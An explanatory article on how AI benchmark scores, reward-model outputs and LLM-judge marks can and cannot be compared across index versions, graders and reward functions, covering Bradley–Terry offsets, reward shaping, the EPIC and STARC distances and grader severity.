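# Comparing Reward and Score Values across Tasks, Graders and Evaluation Sets

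## What a score consists of and what a comparison claims

People who build, test or buy AI systems use numbers to describe how well the systems do. A program may count how many of a thousand questions a language model got right, or another model may mark an essay out of ten. During training, each attempt gets a score, and the training process adjusts the model so that later attempts score higher. Two such numbers often appear side by side in a table or a press release, and the larger one sometimes belongs to the better system, as most readers assume. Whether it does depends on how each number was produced, which the figures alone don't show.

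Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, combines its published results into an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several evaluations with a maximum of 100. Its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), a post of 2 September, reports a score of 62 for Meta's model in its strongest setting. Its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports 57 for OpenAI's model, which came out a day later. The 62 comes from version 4.1.1 of the index and the 57 from version 5, so the five-point gap doesn't show that Meta's model is better. Astra is ahead on both of the versions below. The figures for version 4.3 come from the company's announcement, and the later ones for the two older models come from its *Muse Spark 1.3* and *Claude Opus 5*.

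| Model, strongest setting | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 44 | −7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 37 | −11 |

The models kept their names and settings while the contents of the index changed. In version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the best models had saturated it, scoring too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 94%. The same version added GDP.pdf, which tests work on long professional documents and credits an attempt only if it meets every criterion. The top model on it, Astra, scored 33.2%. Version 4.3 then replaced one edition of Terminal-Bench, whose tasks an agent carries out by typing commands, with a harder one. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 86% on the old edition, and the top score on the new one was 59.1%. Replacing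 a score of 94 with one around 30 lowers any model's average. Version 4.0 had already lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, to leave room for improvement, according to VentureBeat.

### The parts of a score

A *reward* is the number, given to an output or an action, that a training process tries to increase. A *score* is a number that people report to describe how well a system did, without training on it. A *grader* is whatever turns an output into a number. It can be a test suite, a person, a language model with instructions, or a *reward model*, which has usually learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. Some graders use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. The *evaluation set* is the fixed collection of tasks, and the *harness* is the software around the model during a run, including its prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. The same test suite can supply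 rewards during training and scores during evaluation, so both numbers may be calculated the same way.

A score belongs to a combination of system, tasks, grader and conditions. Writing S(model, version) for a total on the index, the misleading comparison splits into two pieces:

S(Astra, 5) − S(Muse, 4.1.1) = [S(Astra, 5) − S(Muse, 5)] + [S(Muse, 5) − S(Muse, 4.1.1)]

57 − 62 = (57 − 37) + (37 − 62) = 20 − 25 = −5

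The 20 is the difference between the systems on one test. The −25 is the change in Muse Spark's own score when the test changed, and it outweighs the difference between the systems. A reader can attribute a difference in scores to the systems only if the tasks, the grader and the conditions were the same, or if someone has measured how changes in them affect the scores.

That measurement also has to match the system being scored. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1 and dropped 19 points in the move to version 5, while Muse Spark dropped 25 and Astra's score rose between versions 4.3 and 5. Because no constant converts scores from one version to another, *linking*, which means relating scores on one scale to scores on another, takes more than subtraction. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps a gallery of models, avoids the problem by storing the totals for 4.3.2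 and 5.0 in separate fields. He enters "N/A" for a model that has no 5.0 total, even if it had an older one.

Which thing counts as the system is less obvious than it looks. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it left the production safeguards switched on. Where they intervened, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed the cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Opus 5 completed those on biology and on developing frontier language models. Those scores therefore belong to three models and a filter. Zapier ran another of the benchmarks, AutomationBench, without stand-ins and counted every intervention as a failure. A reader who sees "Claude Opus 5.5" over both columns is looking at two different systems. (Anthropic's view is that each arrangement probably lowers the model's score.)

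A change in grading can change a system's total even when the system stays the same. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of its evaluations and updated the tasks and grading of a banking benchmark. Most totals changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. That is about two thirds of the 4 points by which its successor beat it a month later in the ordinary high-effort setting. Graders also differ in *severity*, which means that one systematically gives lower marks than another to the same answers.

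The scoring rule is also part of the grader. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 68.5% on 657 business workflows when each workflow earned partial credit for the objectives completed, or zero if Astra breached a guardrail. The same runs scored 41.6% when a workflow counted only if Astra completed every objective without a breach. Both figures are correct, but it would be easy to compare one model's partial-credit score with another's full-completion score by mistake.

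Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives an unusually clean example of how test conditions affect a comparison. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Astra scores 59% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol 40% in the Intelligence Index, where both run in a neutral harness. In the company's separate index of coding agents, where both run in OpenAI's own Codex, they score 56% and 37%. Astra leads by 19 points in each index, but comparing a score from one index with a score from the other would give a lead of 22 or 16. Both models' scores were three points lower in Codex, so the change of set-up didn't affect the difference between them, but the score of another company's model might not change by the same amount. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic sensibly compared the 52.3% it got by running the model in its own set-up with the 51.8% on the public leaderboard.

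### What a comparison can claim

"Astra is better than Muse Spark", "Astra is 20 points better" and "Astra works at the level of a professional" are different claims, and a pair of scores may support one but not the others.

The claim that one system *ranks above* another requires the least. Both systems must take the same test, or the effect of using different tests must be known. A higher score must mean better performance, and the gap must exceed the chance variation between runs. The size of a point doesn't matter when the score is a single mark. The three models in the table rank in the same order on versions 4.3 and 5. This gives the ranking some support, but less than two separate tests would, because the versions share several evaluations.

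To say that one system is better *by a given amount*, one needs a unit that means the same thing all along the scale. Astra leads Muse Spark by 5 points on version 4.3 and by 20 on version 5, so the size of the lead can only be stated for a particular test. The same problem arises within a single test report. From Muse Spark 1.2 to 1.3, the score rose from 18% to 26% on CritPt, a set of physics problems, and from 90% to 94% on GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis called the CritPt result the standout, and it is the larger gain in points (8 versus 4). But the failure rate fell by about a tenth on CritPt (82% to 74%) and by two fifths on GPQA Diamond (10% to 6%). Which result improved more depends on the unit, so anyone comparing them has to justify the choice of unit.

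A claim about *level* can be made about a single system, but it requires a fixed point on the scale that has a meaning outside the scale. GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, reports Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave its scale such a point by setting the performance of human experts at 1000. Muse Spark 1.3 later scored 1754, well above the experts according to the language models that judged the comparisons. In the next revision, Artificial Analysis anchored the scale to a DeepSeek model at 1600 instead. Ratings on the new scale show where a system stands relative to that model, and treating 1000 as the human level requires evidence that human experts would still score 1000.

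Level claims are also the most affected by a strict grader. If a grader marks every answer ten points too low, both systems lose the same ten points, so their ranking and the gap between them stay the same. But a statement such as "the system passes at 60" would be wrong.

Some figures that look like absolute levels only show how a model compares with others. Artificial Analysis compared Astra's score of 57 with a median of 37 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, a later edition of the same page, still gives Astra 57 but puts the median at 44, so Astra's lead over the median shrank by seven points although its score did not change.

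### Scale types, and what averaging assumes

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of which conclusions numbers can support in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted scales into four types by how much one can change the numbers without losing information. On a *nominal* scale, the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. The other three types matter for scores.

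| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | What a reader may conclude | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Which is higher | Places in a race |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a above zero | Also how one gap compares with another | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a above zero | Also "twice as much" | Length |

Elo ratings are at best an interval scale. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5, at medium effort, to 1000 on its AA-Briefcase benchmark. It could have chosen 3000 and raised every other model's rating by the same 2000 points without changing any prediction about which model beats which. A system rated 2000 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1000. A count of solved tasks is a ratio scale, since 40 solved tasks are twice as many as 20. As a measure of ability, the count is a much weaker scale, because the second 20 tasks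 may be far harder than the first.

Stevens's types also give a test of whether one scale is a stretched or shifted copy of another, because the transformation x → ax + b preserves the ratio between two gaps. On version 4.3 of the index, the gap from Astra to Claude Opus 5 is 2 and the gap from Opus 5 to Muse Spark is 3, a ratio of 0.67. On version 5 the gaps are 13 and 7, a ratio of 1.86. Rounding to whole points could explain the difference only if all six totals were off by the full half point, each in the direction needed to bring the ratios together. So even a conversion with both a multiplier and a constant fails for these three models, and only their order carries over.

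Averaging is the most common way to assume an interval scale without noticing. Suppose a grader gives marks from 1 to 10, and we know only that higher is better. On two tasks, system A gets 5 and 5, and system B gets 2 and 9, so B has the higher mean, 5.5 to 5. We could relabel 9 as 7, and 6, 7 and 8 as 5.5, 6 and 6.5, without changing the order of the marks. Since the order is all we know, the new marks are as valid as the old ones, but they lower B's mean to 4.5, below A's 5. Ranking B first assumed that the step from 5 to 9 is worth more than the step from 2 to 5, which the order of the marks doesn't establish.

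Some comparisons of means hold under any relabelling that keeps the marks in order. If both systems' marks are sorted from low to high and each of A's marks is at least as high as B's mark in the same position, no such relabelling can put B's mean ahead. This is the case when A has marks of 5 and 9 and B has marks of 2 and 9.

Frederic Lord, who worked on the theory of mental tests, thought Stevens's rules went too far and replied with a humorous paper, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). In it, a university sells its players their shirt numbers from a machine, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. A statistician averages them, which Stevens's rules forbid for numbers that serve only as names, and finds that a fair shuffle would hardly ever produce such a low average. The calculation is sound, and it addresses whether somebody interfered with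 the machine.

Lord was right that one may compute a mean from any numbers, and that it can be good evidence about the process that produced them. But his average doesn't show that the first-years are worse at football, and people who compare AI systems usually want to draw that kind of conclusion about ability. Stevens himself admitted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results. It seems reasonable to compute the mean and then check whether the winner changes under a few other labellings that keep the order. If it does, the result depends on the choice of labels.

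The first step in checking a comparison is to identify whether it claims a rank, an amount or a level. The next is to check whether both scores come from the same version of the same evaluation set, the same grader and scoring rule, and the same harness and settings, and to find out what ran under each system's name. Where something differs, the two scores should be compared only if its effect has been measured on these systems or very similar ones. The last step is to ask whether the gap exceeds the noise and whether the scale supports the claim.

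## Establishing what a reward value means

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, such as 2.0. Whether 2.0 is high depends on the model's zero point and the size of its unit. With the usual training data, the unit's meaning depends on who judged the answers, and the zero point isn't fixed, so it can differ from prompt to prompt.

### How preferences become rewards

The people whose choices a reward model learns from usually see two answers to the same prompt. The standard way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank sports teams. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from a positive strength p for each answer. The chance that a judge prefers answer i to answer j is i's share of their combined strength:

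P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Writing each strength as p = e^r lets r take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

where σ is the logistic function and r is the reward. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance. A difference of 1 means 73%, a difference of 2 means 88%, and each further unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

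During training, the model outputs r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. For each pair, the training process calculates a loss of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) and adjusts the model to lower the average. Adding one constant to all rewards changes none of the probabilities, just as with Elo ratings. The loss leaves more freedom than that, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone and add it to both rewards:

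[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

The constant cancels whatever its value, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. A data set with ten thousand prompts therefore leaves the zero point of the reward scale undetermined separately for each of them.

The unit of reward reflects how much the judges disagree, so its meaning is specific to those judges. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each judge adds a personal bias to each answer's true value and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution. (A normal distribution gives a similar model that Thurstone proposed in 1927.) If a second group of judges is half as sensitive to the same differences in quality, a reward gap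 of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75, and the predicted preference falls from 82% to 68%.

### What an open zero spoils

The table gives two sets of rewards for the same four answers. The second set adds 4 to both rewards of prompt 2.

| Answer | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better answer | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Prompt 1, worse answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, better answer | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Prompt 2, worse answer | −2.5 | 1.5 |

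The two answers to each prompt differ by 1.5 in both sets of rewards, so the predicted probability that the higher-reward answer is preferred is σ(1.5), or about 82%, in every case. The two sets therefore fit any data comparing answers to the same prompt equally well. But in the first set, both answers to prompt 1 have higher rewards than either answer to prompt 2, while in the second set an answer to prompt 2 has the highest reward. A filter that keeps answers with rewards above 0 discards both answers to prompt 2 under the first set and keeps all four answers under the second. Using this filter to clean training data could remove every answer on a topic without any evidence that those answers were bad.

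Preference data of this kind are enough to rank the answers to one prompt and, if the model fits the judges well, to read the difference in reward between two of those answers as a preference rate. The offset c(x) doesn't affect which of sixteen answers to a question scores highest, since all sixteen share it. It also doesn't affect a comparison of two systems' average rewards when both systems answered exactly the same prompts and one reward model graded them, because each prompt's offset enters both averages and cancels in the difference.

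If answers about medicine average 1.2 and answers about law average −0.3, the gap may come entirely from the different prompts' offsets. A reward threshold has the same weakness, and converting it to a probability doesn't fix it. The logistic function converts a reward of 2.0 to 88%, but that is the chance of beating an answer with reward 0, and nobody has specified which answer that is.

Raw outputs of two reward models are even harder to compare, because the offsets, judges and training objectives may differ. Sun and colleagues also trained reward models as ordinary classifiers, which learn to label each answer separately as a winner or a loser. A classifier's output is roughly the log-odds that an answer wins a random comparison. This is a different quantity from a Bradley–Terry reward, so a 2.0 from one kind of model can't be ranked against a 1.4 from the other. The difference hardly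 matters for picking the best answer with either model, since only the order of its scores counts. In their experiments, the classifiers generally picked better answers, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

### Are the offsets really arbitrary?

The algebra lets each prompt's constant take any value, but a trained network is more constrained because it uses the same parameters for every prompt. Two nearly identical prompts will usually get nearly the same constant. Some of what the network learns also carries over to new prompts. If people reject evasive answers on thousands of prompts, the network learns to give evasive wording a low reward, so two evasive answers to a new prompt will both get low rewards. Those rewards are informative even though no judge compared the two answers with answers to any other prompt.

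Sun and colleagues make this argument theoretically. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer together. With enough comparisons, the learned reward then approaches the true one up to a single additive constant, which would solve the problem of separate zeros. However, the error in their result is an average over the kinds of pairs that the judges compared. If every pair shares a prompt, the result seems to guarantee little about differences between prompts.

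The offsets of a real reward model are better described as unchecked than as arbitrary. One small part is nearly arbitrary. Lambert's example code ends in a linear layer, which by default adds a constant to every output. That constant cancels in the loss, so training on comparisons leaves it at its random starting value. Other parts depend on what the network learned about topics or phrasing, and they may or may not track quality. The usual test can't show whether they do, because it measures how often the model agrees with people on new same-prompt pairs, and a model could score perfectly on it with any c(x).

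### Giving the prompts a common zero

*Centring* is the easier remedy. It uses the same reward model to score an answer to each prompt from a fixed reference system, then subtracts that reward from the rewards of the other answers to the prompt. Suppose the reference answers get 1.0 on prompt 1 and −3.0 on prompt 2 in the first set of rewards. In the second set, the reward for the reference answer to prompt 2 also rises by 4, to 1.0. After subtraction, the two sets are the same, with 1.0 and −0.5 for the answers to prompt 1 and 2.0 and 0.5 for those to prompt 2.

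Subtracting the reference answer's reward puts the reference at zero, so a value of 2.0 predicts an 88% chance that a judge prefers the answer to the reference, and a "keep above 0" filter keeps answers that people would probably prefer to the reference. If a prompt has several reference answers, one can subtract their mean reward, though averaging the separate win probabilities is easier to interpret. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes the same adjustment for any finite set of choices, where one can set the utility of one chosen option to zero without losing information.

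Centred rewards don't measure absolute quality. A mediocre answer gets a high centred reward if the reference system does badly on that prompt. The same limitation is built into the classifiers mentioned above. When every comparison is within one prompt, an output of 0 means an even chance against the other answers that people saw for that prompt.

The more ambitious remedy is to ask people to compare answers to different prompts. A judge sees a tax question with its answer and a request for a poem with its answer, and says which answer does its job better. The two prompts' offsets no longer cancel, so the choice carries information about them. In the example, the better answer to prompt 2 has a 5% chance of being chosen over the better answer to prompt 1 under the first set of rewards, and a 73% chance under the second. A few dozen such comparisons would show which set is closer to people's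 judgments. The comparisons have to link all the prompts into one connected network, which leaves only a single constant, shared by all the prompts, undetermined.

Sun and colleagues had another reason to pair answers from different prompts. Two answers that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, and judges make more mistakes when the answers are close in quality. If the answers' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit on the judge's scale, the judge labels 67.5% of pairs correctly. With a standard deviation of two units, it labels 77.8% correctly. Pairing answers from different prompts widens the average gap in value. Sun and colleagues prove that labels for such pairs are at least as accurate on average as labels for same-prompt pairs if the values have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and accuracy rises with the gap at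 a diminishing rate.

To test the idea, they generated two answers per training prompt with six language models (three base models from the Gemma and LLaMA families and a fine-tuned version of each), using two sets of prompts on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the human judges, with noise added to imitate human error. One group of reward models was trained on 40,000 labels comparing answers to the same prompt, and the other on 40,000 labels comparing randomly matched prompt-and-answer pairs. Each trained reward model then chose the answer it scored highest out of 500 for each new prompt, and the simulated judge's own reward was used to measure the quality of the chosen answers.

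The cross-prompt group did better, especially when the answers in each same-prompt pair were similar. When the researchers built each same-prompt pair from the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt training often taught the reward model almost nothing useful, while cross-prompt labels still worked. The cross-prompt advantage mostly disappeared when they paired the best answer with the worst.

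This is good evidence that cross-prompt labels are useful as training data, but weak evidence about whether they set a common zero. The test was to pick among answers to one prompt, where the offset has no effect. The simulated judges were also reward models, and if they learned from same-prompt pairs, as is usual, nobody has checked their offsets either. Human judges might find it hard to say whether a poem does its job better than an answer to a tax question, or might favour the more appealing prompt. Anyone who collects such labels to fix a common zero should therefore hold some back and test whether the finished rewards predict them.

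### Rewards that a program can check

Many training tasks have answers that a program can verify, such as by comparing a number with the solution or running code against its tests. The grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a reward of 1 means "passed this check" on every task. Because this rule fixes both values, adding a constant such as 4 would make the reward wrong.

The same holds, in a weaker form, for a model trained to predict such results, which Lambert calls an outcome reward model. It learns from single answers labelled 0 or 1 and outputs the probability that an answer is correct. If it is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct, so a threshold makes sense. The label covers only the final result, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still gets a 1.

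Lambert points out that correctness labels alone don't guarantee a fixed zero. Some researchers pair a correct answer with an incorrect one for the same problem and train on the difference. This still produces a Bradley–Terry model, so its scores have arbitrary offsets. The loss function is therefore a more reliable guide to whether zero is fixed than the word "correctness" in a model's description.

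Even when each reward has a fixed meaning, what the average means depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. That same system's mean reward is 0.78 if four fifths of the tasks are easy and 0.42 if four fifths are hard.

### Rewards over a sequence of actions

An agent that works in steps can get a reward at each step. Each action takes the agent from one *state* to another, and its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, with later ones reduced by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. Here again, the same policy can be best under very different reward values.

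In an example with three states, A, B and C, and a discount factor of γ = 0.5, an agent starts in A. It can go straight to C, or go to B and then to C, where it stays with no further reward.

| | Original | Shaped | Shaped, then doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for A to C | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward for A to B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reward for B to C | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Return of the direct route | 4 | 2 | 4 |
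| Return of the route through B | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 | 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6 |

The route through B is best in all three columns, although the second column pays the same for every move and the first pays nothing for the move to B. The second column comes from *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. One gives each state a potential Φ and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

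R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is 2 for A, 8 for B and 0 for C, so the reward for moving from B to C changes from 10 to 10 + 0 − 8 = 2. Each step along a route subtracts the potential that the previous step added, so only the starting state's potential is left to subtract. Every route from A therefore loses 2, so their order doesn't change. Doubling the rewards doubles every return and also preserves the order.

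Ng, Harada and Russell showed as well that any other kind of addition changes the best policy in some environment. Subtracting 4 from each of the three moves looks harmless, but it turns the returns into 0 for the direct route and −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1 for the longer one, so the direct route wins. The agent pays the charge twice if it goes through B. (If staying in C also cost 4 per step for ever, both returns would fall by 8 and the order would survive.)

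The starting state's potential, which shaping subtracts from the return, has the same effect as the prompt offset c(x). It cancels when comparing routes from the same start but distorts comparisons between different starts. Under the original rewards, an agent can get 10 starting from B and 5 starting from A. After shaping, it can get 2 from B and 3 from A, so A is now the better place to start.

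### A distance between reward functions

Comparing two such reward functions number by number is therefore useless. Training an agent on each and comparing their behavior takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may come from the training rather than the reward function. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a direct measure called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It removes the effects of shaping, then those of scale.

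To remove the shaping, one chooses a distribution over states and one over actions, draws S, S′ and A from them independently, and calculates a canonical reward for each move:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s from the original reward, adds γ times the average for leaving s′, and subtracts γ times the overall average. A potential that lowers the reward for leaving s lowers the average for leaving s by the same amount, so it drops out. In the example, if moves that don't exist, such as B to A, have an original reward of 0 and all three states count equally, the move from A to C becomes 4 − 1.33 + 0 − 0.78 = 1.89, the move from A to B becomes −0.44 and the move from B to C becomes 5.89. Starting from the shaped column gives the same three numbers.

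EPIC removes the scale by sampling moves from a *coverage distribution* and calculating the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The EPIC distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), is 0 for equivalent functions, such as the three columns above, and 1 for exact opposites. For reward models that grade a single answer, the counterpart would be to centre each model's rewards within every prompt and then correlate them.

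EPIC can reveal differences that watching an agent would miss. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions for a small grid, one with a "cliff" beside the path that carries a large penalty. An agent that always moves where it intends takes the same route under both, yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. The difference matters once the agent can slip, because the best route then keeps away from the cliff. In a maze task, two learned reward functions at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward produced agents almost as good as one trained on it, while two others at 0.57 and 0.78 produced very poor agents.

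The measured distance between two reward functions depends on which moves are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage that matches the true one except near a false goal, where it gives a higher reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's moves, which never go near the false goal, and 0.40 when measured on a mixture of expert and random moves. Agents trained on Mirage did as badly as those trained on the worst learned function, so a small distance is reassuring only if the sample covers the places an agent might go.

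The canonical reward averages over every combination of states, including moves that can't happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward function was not trained on such a move, so the value it assigns is close to meaningless. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to average over moves that are possible or nearly so. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that both measures become unreliable when the sample covers few of these combinations. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of start and destination, and an agent that moves one cell at a time can produce fewer than 400 of them. They propose another variant that tolerates the gaps.

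### When a small distance guarantees little

Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, raise a more basic objection. They call a distance d *sound* if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to what is at stake. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for its expected return under R₂. The distance is sound if there is one constant U such that, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂ and any policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

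J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The left side is the return lost under R₁ by switching from π₁ to a policy whose return under R₂ is at least as high. The bracket is the gap between the highest and lowest possible returns under R₁. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. The bound that Gleave and colleagues proved earlier still holds, but it grows with the overall size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the gap between the best and worst policies is very small.

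In the three-state example, if the reward for moving from A to C is raised to 6 and the other rewards stay the same, the direct route has the highest return. An agent that took this route under the original rewards would get 4, the worst available return, instead of 5, the best. Yet the EPIC distance between the two reward functions is only 0.095 when all nine pairs of states count equally. Most of the correlation comes from the large reward for moving from B to C, where the agent has no choice. Adding 100 to both functions' reward for moving from C to A, which never happens, changes no policy's return but reduces the distance to 0.009. Adding a larger number would bring the distance arbitrarily close to 0.

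STARC, the alternative that Skalse and colleagues offer, is a family of distances with three steps. In the version they test most, the first step replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy, and S′ is drawn from the states to which the action can really lead. This removes shaping, and it also removes rewards for impossible moves and differences that average out over the possible next states. The second step divides the result by its size, and the third measures how far apart the two results are. With a fixed policy that picks either move from A half the time, the original function becomes +0.5 for going to B, −0.5 for going to C, and 0 for the move from B to C. The altered function gives −0.5, +0.5 and 0, the exact opposite, and so the two are as far apart as the method allows.

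Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and *complete*, meaning that a large distance guarantees that some switch of policy causes a large loss. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

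The guarantee holds for one environment, whereas EPIC is designed not to depend on how the environment works, so its result can still apply if the environment changes. STARC also needs the values V, and Nyanhongo and colleagues consider computing them to take nearly as much computation as training an agent. Estimates can be poor outside small examples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent functions whose true distance is 0. The estimates for the other three functions were 1.26, 1.38 and 1.71, in the expected order, so the estimates could rank the functions but couldn't show that any two were equivalent.

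## Comparing and converting scores from different graders

The EPIC and STARC distances compare reward functions over an agent's moves. Two graders that mark finished answers can be compared more directly by having both mark the same answers. Any systematic difference between their marks then comes from the graders. The shared answers should range from poor to excellent and include some from every system being compared, because a grader may be harsher on good answers than on weak ones, or on one system's answers than on another's.

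Suppose two graders mark five answers out of 100.

| Answer | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 55 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 80 | 65 |
| 5 | 100 | 75 |
| Mean | 70 | 60 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 10 |

Comparing the two graders requires looking at their means, spreads and agreement separately. B's mean is 10 points lower than A's, so B is harsher on average on these answers. B's standard deviation, which measures how widely the marks spread around their mean, is half of A's, so B is 25 points harsher than A on the best answer but 5 points more lenient on the worst. The graders agree perfectly on the order of the answers and on the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so the correlation between their marks is 1.

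The formula for the correlation explains why it can't show severity. If a and b are the two graders' marks for one answer, μ is a grader's mean and σ its standard deviation, then

r = average of [(a − μ_A) / σ_A] × [(b − μ_B) / σ_B]

The correlation formula subtracts each grader's mean and divides by their standard deviation before comparing the marks, which removes any difference in severity or spread. If B took another 30 points off every answer, the correlation would still be 1. Quadratically weighted kappa, a common measure of agreement, penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so it falls when one grader is harsher. But a low kappa doesn't show whether a grader is harsh, lenient or merely erratic.

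When each grader has marked only some of the answers, a statistical model can separate severity from the quality of the answers. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the many-facet Rasch model for marks from 1 to 5 on several aspects of a summary:

log [P(mark c + 1) / P(mark c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the grader, δ the difficulty of scoring well on that aspect, and τ the difficulty of moving from mark c to the next. Raising ρ by 1 divides the odds of the higher mark by e. As with reward models, the data don't determine the zero point, so severities from two separate fits, such as one for people and one for language models, are comparable only if both fits set the zero in the same way.

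### Twelve graders on the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared language-model graders in this way. Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting any marks, then had twelve models each mark 2,377 student essays three times. Of these, 977 were practice answers for ENEM, a Brazilian secondary-school exam that awards up to 200 points on each of five competencies, for a total of 0 to 1000. The other 1,400 were English essays from four sets in ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had marked every essay. The table shows results for seven of the models on the ENEM essays.

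| Grader | Average difference from the human mark | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

Severity spans 219 points, from Llama 3.3 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, while all twelve correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, but their scores differ by 149 points on the same essays. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation, yet its scores are 147 points below the human scale. Divided across the five competencies, the 219-point range is 44 points per competency, which is more than one 40-point step on the scale.

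Trained human markers differ much less. On each ASAP set, the two human markers' average marks differed by less than 1% of the score range, whereas the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15–33% of the range. This comparison is a little unfair, because the extremes of eleven graders (one of the twelve models had become unavailable by then) will usually lie further apart than two people. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and the models' severities still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human pairs'.

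Sunkavalli also divided the variation in the ENEM marks among its sources. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 57% of it, and differences in severity between graders for 17%. Another 14% came from graders disagreeing about particular essays, beyond their differences in general severity, and 8% from a grader giving different marks to the same essay on different runs. No conversion formula that takes only a mark as its input can correct for the 14%, because that disagreement depends on the particular essay.

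Averaging a grader's marks over several runs makes them more stable, but it reduces only the 8% and leaves the grader's bias unchanged. One or two runs were enough to get reasonably consistent marks from every grader. On three of the four ASAP sets, though, even the best model's marks differed more from the human marks than the two human graders' marks differed from each other.

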